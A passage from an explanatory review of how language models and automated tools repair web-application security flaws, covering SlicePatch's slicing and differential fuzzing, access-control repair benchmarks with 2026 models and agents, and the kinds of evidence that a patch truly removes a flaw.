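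To merge the patched slice into the original file, SlicePatch parses both and matches their functions by name and structure, ignoring comments. It replaces functions whose bodies have changed, adds new ones and restores comments where it can. If the model has returned only a fragment, SlicePatch searches for the most similar text by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into another. It extends the match up and down as long as each extra line improves the similarity.

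### Comparing the old application with the new one

SlicePatch first replays the PoC against the patched application and rejects the patch if the attack still works. If the attack fails, SlicePatch tests the patch with directed differential fuzzing. Fuzzing sends a program large numbers of automatically varied inputs. This fuzzing is differential because an unpatched and a patched copy of the application receive the same inputs, and directed because the fuzzer concentrates on a chosen part of the code.

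For each surviving patch, 24 fuzzers run for an hour. The patch passes if it meets three conditions:

- no variant of the attack succeeds on the patched copy;
- PHP reports no syntax errors or fatal errors that the patch has introduced;
- both copies give the same response to harmless requests, apart from details such as timestamps and random tokens.

If two responses differ, SlicePatch repeats the request in case the difference was a passing glitch.

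The fuzzer extends one that Wang, Meng and colleagues (2025) presented in *Predator*. Predator estimates how many steps each block of code is from the target, and a modified PHP interpreter reports how close each request came. The fuzzer keeps the requests that come closest and varies them further. Far from the target, it mostly tries values that it found in the application's code. If the code compares a parameter with the word "edit", for example, then "edit" is worth trying. Near the target it mostly changes individual characters, because a single quotation mark may be enough to expose an injection flaw. The probability of a character-level change is

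0.9 · exp(−(D_min / D_max)(D − 1)²),

where D is the current distance and D_min and D_max are the smallest and largest distances so far. If these are 1 and 8, the probability falls from 90% at distance 1 to about 55% at distance 3 and 12% at distance 5. SlicePatch gives the fuzzer a head start by supplying the address and parameters from the PoC, along with values from the code that the patch changed.

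The fuzzer must also recognise a successful attack. For SQL and command injection, SlicePatch adapts fault escalation, a technique from *Toss a Fault to Your Witcher*. When an input produces a malformed database query, the tool converts the resulting error into a crash signal that fuzzers for C programs can detect. This gives web applications a rough substitute for AddressSanitizer, although it covers only a few kinds of flaw. For cross-site scripting, Predator checks whether the text it injected appears in the page.

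Researchers had compared old and new versions of a program before. *Validation of Automatically Generated Patches* (2019) describes DiffTGen, a tool that searches for inputs on which the two versions differ. An oracle, normally a person, must then decide which version is right. According to *Program Repair by Fuzzing over Patch and Input Space* (2023), several earlier systems used fuzzing only to discard bad patches after the repair program had finished. SlicePatch treats the old application's response to a harmless request as correct, so it doesn't need a person at this stage.

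That assumption is reasonable for most requests, but it would probably not help with the clerk's customer search. The unpatched application returns a database error for O'Brien, so the fuzzer would treat that name as an attack. The patch that deletes every apostrophe stops the error, and the unpatched application returns no correct list of O'Briens to compare with the patched result.

When a patch fails, SlicePatch sends the model a report of the attack that still works, PHP's error log, or the two responses that differ, depending on how it failed, and the model tries again. After several consecutive failures, SlicePatch asks the model to identify the vulnerable lines again, since rewriting the slice won't help if it came from the wrong place.

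### Results on 96 flaws

Wang and Meng tested SlicePatch on 96 known flaws in 12 applications: 67 SQL injections, 22 cases of cross-site scripting and seven command injections. They ran it with seven models and spent about 70 person-hours reviewing the successful patches by hand. The middle columns of the table count rejected patches, and one flaw can have many.

| Model (release tested) | Flaws repaired | PoC still works | Variant still works | PHP errors | Harmless request changed | Cost per flaw |
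|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 91 (94.79%) | 204 | 25 | 26 | 1 | $0.46 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 91 (94.79%) | 378 | 52 | 141 | 30 | $0.72 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet (May 2025) | 87 (90.63%) | 393 | 110 | 96 | 4 | $0.79 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 (84.38%) | 1,541 | 271 | 275 | 646 | $0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (June 2025) | 77 (80.21%) | 355 | 71 | 56 | 1 | $1.23 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 73 (76.04%) | 1,206 | 50 | 160 | 337 | $1.55 |
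| Gemini 2.5 Flash (June 2025) | 66 (68.75%) | 425 | 13 | 108 | 27 | $0.12 |

For comparison, WAP, the rule-based tool from 2014, repaired 35.42% of the flaws. Wang and Meng also tried zero-shot prompting, in which the model gets no example repairs. In one prompt they deleted the vulnerable code and asked the model to fill the gap, and in another they left the code in place as a comment. The best zero-shot result for any single model was 46.88%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash with the second prompt, even though that model was the weakest of the seven inside SlicePatch.

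SlicePatch is also a zero-shot system in this sense, but it runs the model in a loop of tests and retries. Wang and Meng estimate that it makes about eight rounds of attempts per flaw. The comparison is therefore between a complete system and a much simpler use of the same models. But Wang and Meng gave WAP and the zero-shot prompts the correct vulnerable files, whereas SlicePatch had to find them.

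The average repair took 81 minutes, probably mostly because of the hour of fuzzing. The computing cost is unlikely to deter anyone with a critical flaw to fix, though Agentic Autofix is much faster.

With the results of all seven models combined, SlicePatch repaired all 80 flaws in the eight smaller applications, but only 13 of the 16 in the four largest (OpenEMR, Joomla, WordPress and phpMyAdmin). Thirty of the 96 flaws come from four programs with fewer than 15,000 lines each, including a hospital management system and a program for booking doctors' appointments. A company with a large application should therefore expect a success rate lower than 94.79%, at least with these models.

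Finding the right code was the main difficulty in two of the large applications. Wang and Meng checked all 114 of GPT-5's attempts to locate a flaw, and 93 were correct. Every attempt succeeded in ten of the 12 applications. In the other two, GPT-5 was right in nine of 14 attempts on OpenEMR but only one of 17 on phpMyAdmin, a tool for managing databases.

Models may also have seen the published fixes for old flaws during training. To test for this, Wang and Meng looked separately at 28 flaws that either became public after a model's training data ended or had no published patch. The set varied by model: GPT-5 repaired all 22 of its flaws, and the two Claude models repaired all 21 of theirs. Memorised patches cannot explain these results. However, none of the 28 flaws was in OpenEMR or phpMyAdmin, and 17 were in the appointment and login systems, so the results are little evidence of how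 well the models repair unfamiliar flaws in large applications.

### What comparison testing catches

Across the seven models, SlicePatch rejected 7,002 patches. Replaying the PoC eliminated 4,502, and comparison testing eliminated the other 2,500, or 35.70%. Wang and Meng write that without comparison testing, "over one-third of seemingly correct patches" would have been accepted by mistake. But the 35.70% is a share of all rejected patches, including those that failed the PoC replay and so never seemed correct.

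A more useful figure is the share of PoC-passing patches that failed the comparison. The paper does not report it, but its tables allow an estimate, assuming SlicePatch accepted one patch for each flaw it repaired. With GPT-5, it accepted 91 patches and rejected 52 that had passed the PoC, so the share is 52 of about 143, or 36%. The similarity to 35.70% is a coincidence. The same calculation gives 82% for all seven models together (2,500 of about 3,066) and 94% for DeepSeek V3 alone.

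These percentages are shares of patches, and a difficult flaw can produce many bad patches before SlicePatch finds a good one or gives up. Wang and Meng also ran GPT-5 without comparison testing, so that SlicePatch stopped at the first patch that passed the PoC. In that run, it repaired 80 flaws instead of 91. Another 13 flaws ended in a failed patch, and for three more GPT-5 did not find the vulnerable code. Therefore, at most 13 of the 93 final patches, or 14%, passed the PoC but were wrong. For a single GPT-5 patch that stops the known attack, 14% is probably a better guide than 36% to the risk that the patch is wrong.

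Of the 52 patches by GPT-5 that failed the comparison, 26 caused PHP errors. A page that crashes may well stop the attack too, so such a patch can pass a replay. An ordinary syntax checker could catch some of these errors in seconds. Another 25 were incomplete fixes that a variant of the attack could get past, and these are the cases where fuzzing is hardest to replace. Only one changed the response to a harmless request. Weaker models produced far more such patches, with 646 from DeepSeek V3 and 337 from GPT-4o.

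### How much code to show the model

Wang and Meng repeated the experiment with GPT-5 and different amounts of code in the input. "Too long" in the table means that the input was more text than the model can process at once. The cost excludes those cases.

| Code given to GPT-5 | Repaired | Too long | Flaw not located | Patch failed | Cost per flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The slice | 91 (94.79%) | 0 | 3 | 2 | $0.46 |
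| The vulnerable function only | 75 (78.13%) | 4 | 3 | 14 | $1.09 |
| All the code that the attack ran | 70 (72.92%) | 9 | 4 | 13 | $0.89 |
| The whole application | 26 (27.08%) | 50 | 1 | 19 | $1.07 |

In the last result, 50 of the 70 failures happened because the application did not fit in the model's context window. Among the 46 flaws where it did fit, GPT-5 repaired 26, or 57%. Those applications were presumably among the smaller ones, where repair is easier, so irrelevant code does seem to have hurt, but much less than the drop from 95% to 27% suggests. Models that can read more text at once would avoid some of the failures, though an application the size of OpenEMR would still be too long for most of them.

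A single function often gave GPT-5 too little context. The model wrote nearly three times as much text per flaw as with the slice, and the cost more than doubled. It still scored 78.13%, compared with 43.75% for the better of the two zero-shot prompts. The tests, retries and the rest of the system therefore seem to have contributed more than the slice did.

Research on ordinary bugs gives mixed support for slicing. The most favourable result comes from *CausalRepair* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which uses DeepSeek-V3 to repair Java programs. *CausalRepair* uses dynamic slicing, which keeps only the statements that influenced the result in one particular run. It fixed 313 bugs with the slice and 230 without it.

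An example from Wu and colleagues shows why a slice can help. A Java program stores text in a block of memory and keeps a separate count of how many characters are in use. Deleting a word lowers the count but leaves the old letters in memory. A later search goes through the whole block and finds the deleted word. The error appears in the search function, but a model given only that function cannot infer that deletion leaves old letters behind. The slice includes the line in another function that lowers the count, which makes the right repair fairly obvious. When Wu and colleagues gave the model the whole surrounding code, which also included that line, the model did not identify it as important.

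Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), in *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, found much less benefit. They gave GPT-5-mini 500 bugs from Python projects and tested 61 combinations of files, functions and lines, with one attempt per bug. They took the correct locations from the developers' fixes. With only a description of the bug, the model fixed 3.6% of the bugs. Adding the files that needed changing raised this to 56.2%, and the best combination reached 63.4%.

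That best combination included other files that a language model had selected, so more code can help if it is relevant. In 17 of 20 comparisons, this selection beat a mechanical rule that added every file that imported the faulty one or that the faulty one imported. It also needed less text, about 58,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read) instead of 96,000.

Slicing made little difference in their study. The settings in each of 12 pairs differed only in whether the prompt listed just the faulty lines or also the lines in their slice. Adding the slice lowered the score in seven pairs and raised it in five, never by more than 3.6 percentage points. With only one attempt per bug, much of the difference could be chance.

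This does not contradict the results for SlicePatch, because the two studies used slices differently. Sepidband and colleagues always included the full text of the files, so a slice only drew attention to certain lines. SlicePatch uses the slice to remove code and to bring together pieces from different files. Sepidband and colleagues also made each slice from a single file, without running the code, so their slices could not have connected `wp_insert_post()` with `process()` as a recording does.

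An agent that can open files may depend less on what its prompt contains. *AgenticRepair* (2026) describes an agent that repairs the kinds of flaws AddressSanitizer detects, and tests it without each type of prepared information. Removing information about the code's structure lowered the repair rate by 1.5 percentage points, or three flaws out of 200, and removing information about how the program ran lowered it by half a point. The model in SlicePatch, by contrast, cannot look up anything outside the slice when it writes a patch. Slices probably matter less for the agents of late 2026 than they did for GPT-5 in this set-up, although they should still save money.

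### Where the method fails

SlicePatch needs a working PoC, and most CVE records do not include one. WordPress has had many publicly known flaws, but Wang and Meng found only one with a usable PoC. They argue that maintainers normally want a PoC anyway to confirm a report, and that writing one takes less effort than repairing the flaw by hand. *AutoVulnPHP* (2026) describes a system that detects and locates PHP flaws by analysing source code, with a localisation rate of 81.0%, but a repair also requires a correct patch.

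The prototype also handles only SQL injection, cross-site scripting and command injection, because these are the only flaws Predator can detect. Missing permission checks would need a different approach, because they leave nothing in the recording.

The fuzzer has limits even for the three supported types. Predator recognises cross-site scripting only if the injected text comes back in the immediate response, so it misses attacks in which an application stores a malicious review and displays it to later visitors. It also cannot handle forms that contain a hidden random token, a common protection against forged requests. Wang and colleagues had to remove these tokens from WeBid, an auction application, before testing it.

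An hour may be too short as well. In the original tests of Predator, nine of 25 known flaws took more than an hour on average to trigger, and one in OpenEMR took 10.5 hours. All nine are among the 96 flaws in the SlicePatch study. The times are not directly comparable, because SlicePatch runs 24 fuzzers at once and starts from a working attack, while Predator started from empty requests. Still, a patch could block the easy variants and leave a difficult one, so an hour without a successful attack is only moderate evidence that the patch is safe.

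The fuzzer also concentrates on the web address in the PoC, so it can miss other routes to the same flaw. *SQLiFuzz* (Dharmaadi, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes CVE-2025-7670, a flaw in a WordPress plug-in that lists old posts. Visitors could reach the same database code through an ordinary web page, which cleaned the input, or through a programming interface, which did not. A patch that fixes the database code protects both routes. In an application where neither route cleaned the input, a model could add the cleaning step only to the route used in the PoC. SlicePatch would probably accept that patch, because neither the recording nor the fuzzer would have covered the other route.

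In the same paper, Dharmaadi and colleagues object to treating every database error as a sign of injection. They watched the traffic between several applications and their databases, and saw errors with innocent causes, such as a duplicate entry in Drupal or an over-long column name in Casdoor. If a fuzzer counts such an error as a successful attack, it will reject a good patch.

Wang and Meng report two correct patches that SlicePatch rejected for another reason. The flaws were in OpenEMR and phpMyAdmin, in scripts that can also change permissions or database settings. During fuzzing, such a change might succeed on one copy of the application and fail on the other. From then on the two copies gave different responses, which SlicePatch attributed to the patch. Restoring the database between tests would probably solve this, but Wang and Meng decided against it because it would slow testing.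 The two flaws were among the three that SlicePatch failed to repair with any model, so the final score understates how well the models did. In the third case, also in phpMyAdmin, the slice left out code that the model needed.

They also found that SlicePatch had accepted one broken patch, for an SQL injection flaw in Piwigo, a photo-sharing application. The patch contained a syntax error in a script that also handled logins, so nobody could log in. The fuzzer's login attempts failed for the whole hour. It recorded no successful attacks and no errors, so the patch passed. Wang and Meng changed the fuzzer to reject a patch if logins keep failing, and the problem did not recur.

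## Repair of missing permission checks

When a permission check is missing, the application runs the same code whether a customer opens their own invoice or a stranger's. A recording of the attack therefore looks normal, and there is no hostile input to trace back from a sink. To add the missing check, a repair system has to know who is supposed to see the invoice.

Duarte, Oke and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABSENTIA* that a rule against SQL injection fits every application, whereas a page that fetches an invoice without checking who owns it breaks no general rule. The code would be correct if users were meant to share all their invoices, and harmless if another part of the application had already limited each customer to their own. An analyser that looks only at the query can therefore report only every page that fetches a record by number, or none of them.

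Duarte and colleagues tested several tools on 30 published access-control flaws in 25 open-source applications. CodeQL and Semgrep found none. A language-model agent given no particular method found three. The same model found 19 when it had to go through each route, infer what the route should guarantee and construct a request that would violate it. Coverage probably explains much of the difference, since half the applications have at least 220 routes. A second model reviewed the system's reports and confirmed only 51% of them.

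### A check that restricts nobody

Even when a check is present, it can be hard to recognise or judge. Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Suspected Until Inspected*, list five common forms. The code can:

- compare the record's owner with the user;
- limit the database query to the user's own records;
- call a function that looks up the user's permissions;
- confirm that the record belongs to another record, such as a project, that the user may open;
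- admit only certain roles, such as administrators.

The check may also be several files away from the code it protects. Wherever it is, it must verify that the logged-in user is allowed to perform the requested operation on the requested record, and end the request if not. For example, checking that a user may read an invoice isn't enough to protect code that deletes it.

In a popular business-intelligence platform, Yang and colleagues found a check that fails the second of these conditions. Users of the platform create access tokens, which let their programs log in, and can delete them by number. Before deleting a token, the code calls the right permission function with the right action and type of record, and stops if the function returns a refusal. But the code builds the token description it passes to the function from the user's own identity and the number in the request, instead of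 from the stored token, so every token appears to belong to the user. Anyone who learns the number of another person's token can delete it.

The researchers asked a language model to find authorisation flaws in this code, and it reported none. When they asked whether the deletion was restricted, it cited the useless check. A model that repairs code could presumably write a check like this, and a model that reviews the patch might approve it.

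Their own tool, FLINT, combines a language model with a separate program. The model lists the data accesses that need a check and identifies code that appears to protect them. The program then traces where each value in the supposed check comes from, and only the program can mark an access as protected. On 69 pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions on average, compared with 46.7% for the same model used alone. FLINT only detects flaws, but the same tracing could in principle test a check that a model has written.

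### Copying a check from elsewhere

*Fix Me Up* (Son, McKinley and Shmatikov, 2013) describes FixMeUp, a PHP repair tool that copies a correct check from another part of the application, much as GenProg reused a length check to repair a web server. The earliest repair tools, including FixMeUp, didn't try to work out the policy. A developer marks one correct check, the operation it protects and the user role it applies to. FixMeUp works out which statements the check depends on, then looks for places where the same role can reach a protected operation without those statements and inserts any that are missing.

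In an auction application called DNscript, for example, the page for accepting a bid checked that the visitor was a member, but a page that deleted records of closed bids did not. The programmer had either forgotten the check or not realised that visitors could open the second page directly by typing its address. FixMeUp copied the membership check into the second page.

FixMeUp proposed 38 repairs in ten PHP applications, and 30 of them fixed real flaws. Seven added a check to code that already had a different one, such as a CAPTCHA. For the remaining repair, the tool warned that the surrounding code had changed the meaning of the check. Son and colleagues write that FixMeUp can guarantee that the copied check enforces the same policy as the original. The guarantee does not cover whether the programmer wanted that policy there.

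Later tools kept the same basic approach. *Patching Logic Vulnerabilities for Web Applications Using LogicPatcher* (Monshizadeh, Naldurg and Venkatakrishnan, 2016) focuses on finding exactly where to insert the new code. DRacv (2025) puts a separate guard file in front of the vulnerable page. Liu and colleagues point out that all three tools can only add a missing check and follow fixed templates or patterns. They could not have repaired the token page, where a check existed but tested the wrong thing.

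### Closure and preservation

Before testing whether language models do better, Liu and colleagues had to define a correct repair. They begin with the intended policy, *P*, which labels every possible request "allow" or "deny". The application's designers or its legal obligations determine this policy, even if nobody has written it down. The implemented policy, *P*_impl, is what the code actually does with each request. The two can disagree in two ways:

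Under-restriction set: Vuln = {requests that *P* denies and *P*_impl allows}

Over-restriction set: Over = {requests that *P* allows and *P*_impl denies}

An application has a broken-access-control vulnerability if the under-restriction set contains at least one request. A patch is an effective repair of a reported flaw if it meets two conditions:

- **Closure:** the patched application denies every request that exploits the reported flaw.
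- **Preservation:** the over-restriction set does not grow, or Over(patched) ⊆ Over(original).

The paper also gives a formula for preservation that requires the patched application to allow every request the original allowed. Read literally, this includes the attack, so no patch could both satisfy the formula and block the attack. The version with sets avoids this problem.

Suppose the policy for the invoice page lets customers see their own invoices and lets the shop's accountants see everyone's. The table compares two patches.

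| Request | Intended policy | Before any patch | Patch: owner only | Patch: owner or accountant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer opens own invoice | Allow | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Customer opens a stranger's invoice | Deny | Allows | Denies | Denies |
| Accountant opens a customer's invoice | Allow | Allows | Denies | Allows |
| **Closure?** | | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Preservation?** | | Yes | No | Yes |

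If someone reports that customers can read each other's invoices, the obvious fix is the owner-only patch. That person has no reason to mention accountants, so a programmer or model has to learn about them from the rest of the application.

Closure applies only to the reported flaw. If customers can also download strangers' invoices from an unreported export page, a patch that does not fix that page can still count as effective. Preservation is similarly lenient, because a patch may still refuse legitimate requests that the old code refused.

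### The 46 flaws and their tests

Liu and colleagues' collection, BAC-Bench, has 46 flaws from six applications. It is separate from Duarte and colleagues' collection of 30 flaws, which has the same name. Of the 46 flaws, 20 are in Memos, a note-taking platform written in Go, and 10 are in OpenEMR. BookWyrm, a social network for readers, and XWiki, a knowledge-management system, have five each. The other six are in Apache InLong, which moves data between systems, and the cloud-storage platform Nextcloud.

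One application, Memos, contains 43% of the flaws, so a model that happens to handle its code well has a considerable advantage. Liu and colleagues do not list unauthorised access to a single field, the finest-grained kind of flaw, among the types covered.

For each flaw, the model receives the description from the public record and a written account of the attack, but no attack code. A maintainer reading a security advisory has about the same information.

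Two programs then test the patch. One attempts the attack and must reliably detect whether it worked. For the invoice page, it would put a long random string in the victim's invoice, log in as another customer, request the invoice and search the response for the string. Nobody could guess the string, so finding it proves that the attacker has read the invoice. Earlier tools often compared whole responses and applied a similarity threshold, which caused false alarms.

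Attacks that change data need a different test, because the response may be the same whether or not the change went through. The program has the attacker write the random string and then looks for it in the victim's row of the database. It also rereads the record through the application, as the victim would.

The second program checks that the fix preserves legitimate access. It logs in as someone who should have access, performs the operation, and uses the same evidence to confirm that it succeeded. Where a project has its own tests, the researchers run those too, although they seldom cover the page and roles involved in a flaw. Any attack program that changes data creates that data first and restores the old state afterwards, which SlicePatch did not do.

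A language model drafted the test programs with security experts, who reviewed each one and ran it on the unpatched application. Every attack succeeded, and every legitimate operation worked. The tests can therefore detect the original flaw, but they may not detect when a patch blocks legitimate users. For example, the owner-only patch passes if the functional test for the invoice page logs in only as a customer.

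### What the models repaired

The study tested eight models released between April and June 2026 under three conditions. In the simplest, the model received the files that the maintainers' patch had changed and had to produce a complete diff in a single response. The other two conditions added scaffolds, meaning software around the model that supplies files and feedback. The first scaffold returned the error message if a patch did not apply and allowed up to five more attempts. The second gave the model a list of the application's files instead of the changed files themselves, and let it request files for up to ten rounds.

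Two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, explored the code in their own way. The researchers cut off network access so that no system could look up the official patch. Each system tried to repair every flaw three times, and the table shows the average share of effective patches.

| Model | Single response | With feedback on failed patches | With feedback and file exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
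| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.43% | 56.52% | 75.36% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.87% | 58.70% | 73.19% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 38.41% | 55.07% | 71.01% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.43% | 40.58% | 64.49% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.30% | 40.58% | 63.77% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 36.23% | 55.80% | 62.32% |
| MiMo-V2.5 Pro | 26.09% | 39.86% | 60.14% |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 37.68% | 62.32% | 57.97% |
| **Average of eight models** | **37.68%** | **51.18%** | **66.03%** |

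Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8, repaired 78.99%, and Codex, running on GPT-5.5, repaired 76.81%. Their average is 77.90%.

The data cannot show which of the two agents is better, because small differences between these scores mean little. One flaw is worth about two percentage points, and the same system's score can change noticeably from run to run. Claude Code repaired 39 flaws in its first run, 33 in its second and 37 in its third. For the eight models in the single-response condition, the gap between a model's best and worst runs averaged 8.69 points, and for DeepSeek-V4 Pro it was 15.

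Part of the gap between the agents' 77.90% and the 66.03% for models with both scaffolds also comes from the agents running on two of the strongest models. Those two models averaged 74.28% with both scaffolds and no commercial agent. On these flaws, most of an agent's advantage seems to come from two simple abilities, opening files and seeing error messages.

Most of the flaws had been public since about 2022, so the official fixes may have been in the models' training data. Liu and colleagues found almost no exact copies of those fixes in a sample of the models' patches.

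### Patches that never reached the tests

In the single-response condition, 37.50% of the patches could not be applied to the code. For each change, a diff has to include the number of lines covered in the old file and the number that will replace them, and it has to reproduce the surrounding lines exactly. The standard tool for applying patches, `git apply`, rejects the diff if any of this is wrong.

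Qwen3.7-Max wrote a sensible-looking permission check for a flaw in OpenEMR, but gave the patch's line counts as eight old and 13 new instead of nine and 16. In a patch for BookWyrm, Kimi K2.7-Code included a blank line that was not in the original file. Claude Opus 4.8 once gave a function name where the line numbers should have been. Other patches contained explanations in plain English or an ellipsis in place of code.

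Only 42.03% of Claude Opus 4.8's patches could be applied, compared with 86.96% of GPT-5.5's. Among the patches that could be applied, 72% of Claude Opus 4.8's and 70% of GPT-5.5's were effective, so the gap between the two models in the first column mainly reflects how well they format diffs. Comparing only these patches is slightly unfair to GPT-5.5 if Claude Opus 4.8 correctly formatted only the easier ones.

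When the models received error messages, the share of their patches that applied rose to 96.11%. The share of effective repairs rose much less, from 37.68% to 51.18%. GLM-5.2's share of usable patches rose from 64.49% to 97.83%, but its share of effective repairs fell slightly. Evidently, some of the badly formatted patches would have failed as repairs even with correct formatting.

File exploration helped mainly with stopping attacks. It raised the share of patches that passed the attack test from 56.88% to 72.37%, but the share that passed the functional test only from 77.45% to 78.35%. An XWiki flaw shows what a model can miss when it cannot explore other files. The repair had to check whether an account was disabled. In the single-response condition, Kimi K2.7-Code wrote a check for a nonexistent property called "disabled". XWiki uses a property called "active", which is 0 for a disabled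 account. The official patch did not change the file that defines this property, so the model had not seen that file and guessed the name.

### Four ways for a repair to fail

To find out why patches failed, Liu and colleagues examined each one along four dimensions: position, coverage, mechanism and content.

**Position** is where the patch puts the check. The check must be on the path that the attacker's request takes and run early enough to stop the operation. In Memos, users could edit each other's notes. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote a function that refuses an edit unless the user owns the note or is an administrator, but the code that handles edit requests never calls it, so the attack still works.

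**Coverage** is the share of the vulnerable operations that the patch protects. For each flaw, the researchers counted the operations that shared the same cause before looking at any patches. One InLong flaw affected three operations, letting users delete, stop or restart other people's data sources. A patch that guards only deletion would cover one of the three. The Memos maintainers made this kind of mistake in their official patch for CVE-2022-4803, which left at least one of two vulnerable operations unprotected.

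**Mechanism** is how the patch carries out the check. In March 2023 OpenEMR's maintainers added a permission check to the prescription module, where receptionists had been able to write prescriptions for any patient. The application identifies this permission by the code "rx", but the patch looked it up by its display name, "prescriptions". The lookup found no such permission, so the application blocked doctors as well as receptionists. A user reported the problem in May, and the maintainers corrected the name the next day.

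**Content** is the policy that the check enforces. In CVE-2022-1177, another OpenEMR flaw, front-office and accounting staff wrongly had a permission for patient reports. DeepSeek-V4 Pro made the report page check for this permission but did not remove it from the two groups, so their members pass the new check.

Liu and colleagues used this scheme to evaluate the 2,735 patches that applied and, where necessary, compiled. Of these, 810 failed at least one test. A patch can fail in more than one dimension.

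| Dimension | Share of all 2,735 patches | Share of the 810 failed patches |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 6.00% | 20% |
| Coverage | 10.60% | 36% |
| Mechanism | 18.21% | 61% |
| Content | 23.44% | 79% |

Patches fail most often on content and least often on position. In most conditions, the models had an unfair advantage on position because they received only the files that needed changing. But when they had to find the files themselves, the failure rate for position was even lower, at 4.36%. In Cheng's results on the course platform, by contrast, most failed patches changed the wrong part of the code. Models have improved since then, and a published advisory often names the page or function involved.

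The figures for all patches are probably a little low because the researchers assumed that any patch that passed both tests was right in every dimension, and for coverage they considered only the route that the advisory described. A language model assigned the labels. Three doctoral students independently relabelled 108 of the failed patches, and their majority verdict matched the model's labels in 96.3% of cases overall and 92.6% for content, the hardest dimension to judge.

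Failed patches were more often too weak than too strict. Of the 810 failures, 588 let the attack through but kept the legitimate operation working, 169 stopped the attack but broke the legitimate operation, and 53 failed both tests. The 169 overly strict patches were about 8% of the 2,094 that stopped the attack. Content was at fault in 72% of them, while position and coverage were each at fault in fewer than 10%. The models had usually put the check in the right place but enforced the wrong rule, as in the owner-only patch that locks out the accountants.

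Compared with feedback alone, file exploration cut the failure rate for coverage by 66%, from 16.59% to 5.64%, and the failure rate for content by 42%, from 31.57% to 18.30%. A model can find a neighbouring function with the same flaw by reading the code, but it may search the whole application without finding the right policy, because the only evidence of that policy is the code that implements it incorrectly.

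### When the maintainers' patch is wrong

Many studies treat the maintainers' official patch as the correct answer. Liu and colleagues ran the 46 official patches through the same tests, and five failed at least one. One of the five was the faulty prescription check, and three were for Memos. Two of the Memos patches let the attack through, and the third failed both tests.

The fifth was for CVE-2022-4505, a flaw in OpenEMR's online patient portal. A patient could open somebody else's appointment by changing the appointment number in a request. The official patch, from August 2022, fetches a list of the logged-in patient's appointments and searches it for the requested number with PHP's `array_search()`. The function returns the position of the match, counting from 0, or `false` if there is no match.

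PHP treats the number 0 as false unless the code uses a strict comparison, and the patch did not use one. When a patient requested the first appointment in their own list, the application treated it as missing and returned an error. A patient with only one appointment could not open it. The patch does stop the attack, and it would also pass a functional test in which the patient opened the second appointment in the list.

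The maintainers switched to a strict comparison in August 2024, nearly two years later. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote a patch that avoids the problem. It looks up in the database which patient the appointment belongs to and checks that this is the logged-in patient. In Liu and colleagues' terms, the official patch had the right position, coverage and content, and failed only in its mechanism.

For each of the five flaws whose official patch was defective, at least one model produced a patch that passed both tests. The study collected 78 attempts at each flaw from ten systems, which makes this result less impressive. Overall, the maintainers did better than any model, with 41 of their 46 patches passing (89%), compared with 78.99% for Claude Code. The official patches are still a poor standard to grade against without testing, because a model that copied the portal patch exactly would have locked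 patients out.

The maintainers' April 2023 patch for the InLong flaw added permission checks to the three vulnerable operations (deleting, stopping and restarting a data source), and it passed both tests. Many of the models' patches also added a check to a fourth function, `forceDelete`, which deletes all the sources in a given group and data stream. The advisory had not mentioned this function, and no one had told the models to look at it.

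Liu and colleagues read the code, wrote a new attack and confirmed that `forceDelete` had the same flaw. The flaw had gone unnoticed for more than three years after the maintainers repaired the functions next to it, and they patched it in June 2026. In Apache's advisory, *CVE-2026-63040*, Zhang (2026) rates the flaw as moderate and warns that any logged-in user could mark every data source as deleted. Lutra Security's copy of the public record, also titled *CVE-2026-63040* (2026), credits Mingrui Liu, the study's first author, with finding it.

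Under the definition of closure, the 2023 patch always counted as an effective repair, because nobody had reported `forceDelete`. Models that protected the function scored no higher than those that left it open. Zhang's advisory lists only versions from 2.0.0 up to but not including 2.4.0 as affected, but Liu and colleagues report that their attack worked on version 1.6.0, so it is worth checking the function in any 1.x version still in use.

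## Testing whether the flaw is gone

The maintainers' 2023 patch for Apache InLong stopped every attack in the advisory, but a neighbouring function with the same flaw remained vulnerable for three more years. Replaying those attacks could not have revealed that function's flaw. Researchers use several kinds of evidence, some much stronger than others, to show that a patch has removed a flaw. The table lists them from weakest to strongest and gives, for each, a wrong patch to the clerk's customer search that would still pass.

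| Evidence | What it establishes | A wrong patch that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The patch resembles the official one | The code looks similar | Copies the official parameterised query for surnames, but still pastes in the customer number |
| The PoC fails | One particular request no longer works | Refuses the exact surname that the PoC sends |
| Variants of the PoC fail | None of the requests tried works | Escapes surnames typed into the search page, but leaves the unsafe query in a shared function that a nightly report also calls |
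| The root cause is gone | No input can change the structure of the query | Uses a placeholder but leaves the old quotation marks around it, so the search finds nobody |

### Resemblance to the official fix

The easiest way to evaluate a patch is to compare its text with the maintainers' patch. An exact match requires identical code. CodeBLEU, a common similarity score, gives partial credit for shared wording and structure. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *PATCHEVAL* that both methods can reject a correct patch because it is written differently.

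Scores that compare a patch's text with the developers' fix can also rate a wrong patch highly. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (Garg and Degiovanni, 2025) describes CVE-2018-1000850, a flaw in a Java function that inserts a value into a placeholder in a web address. An attacker could choose a value that led out of the permitted directory. The developers' fix builds the finished address and checks it for steps such as `..`. An artificial version of the flaw differs by one word in that check. It examines the placeholder's name (`name`) instead of the finished address (`newRelativeUrl`), so the attack still works.

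The official patch is also an imperfect standard. Maintainers often combine a security fix with unrelated changes, so Wei and colleagues had four researchers reduce 1,000 official patches to the lines relevant to the fix. A second team then revised 103 of the reduced patches. An official patch without unrelated changes can still be wrong, as OpenEMR's appointment patch was.

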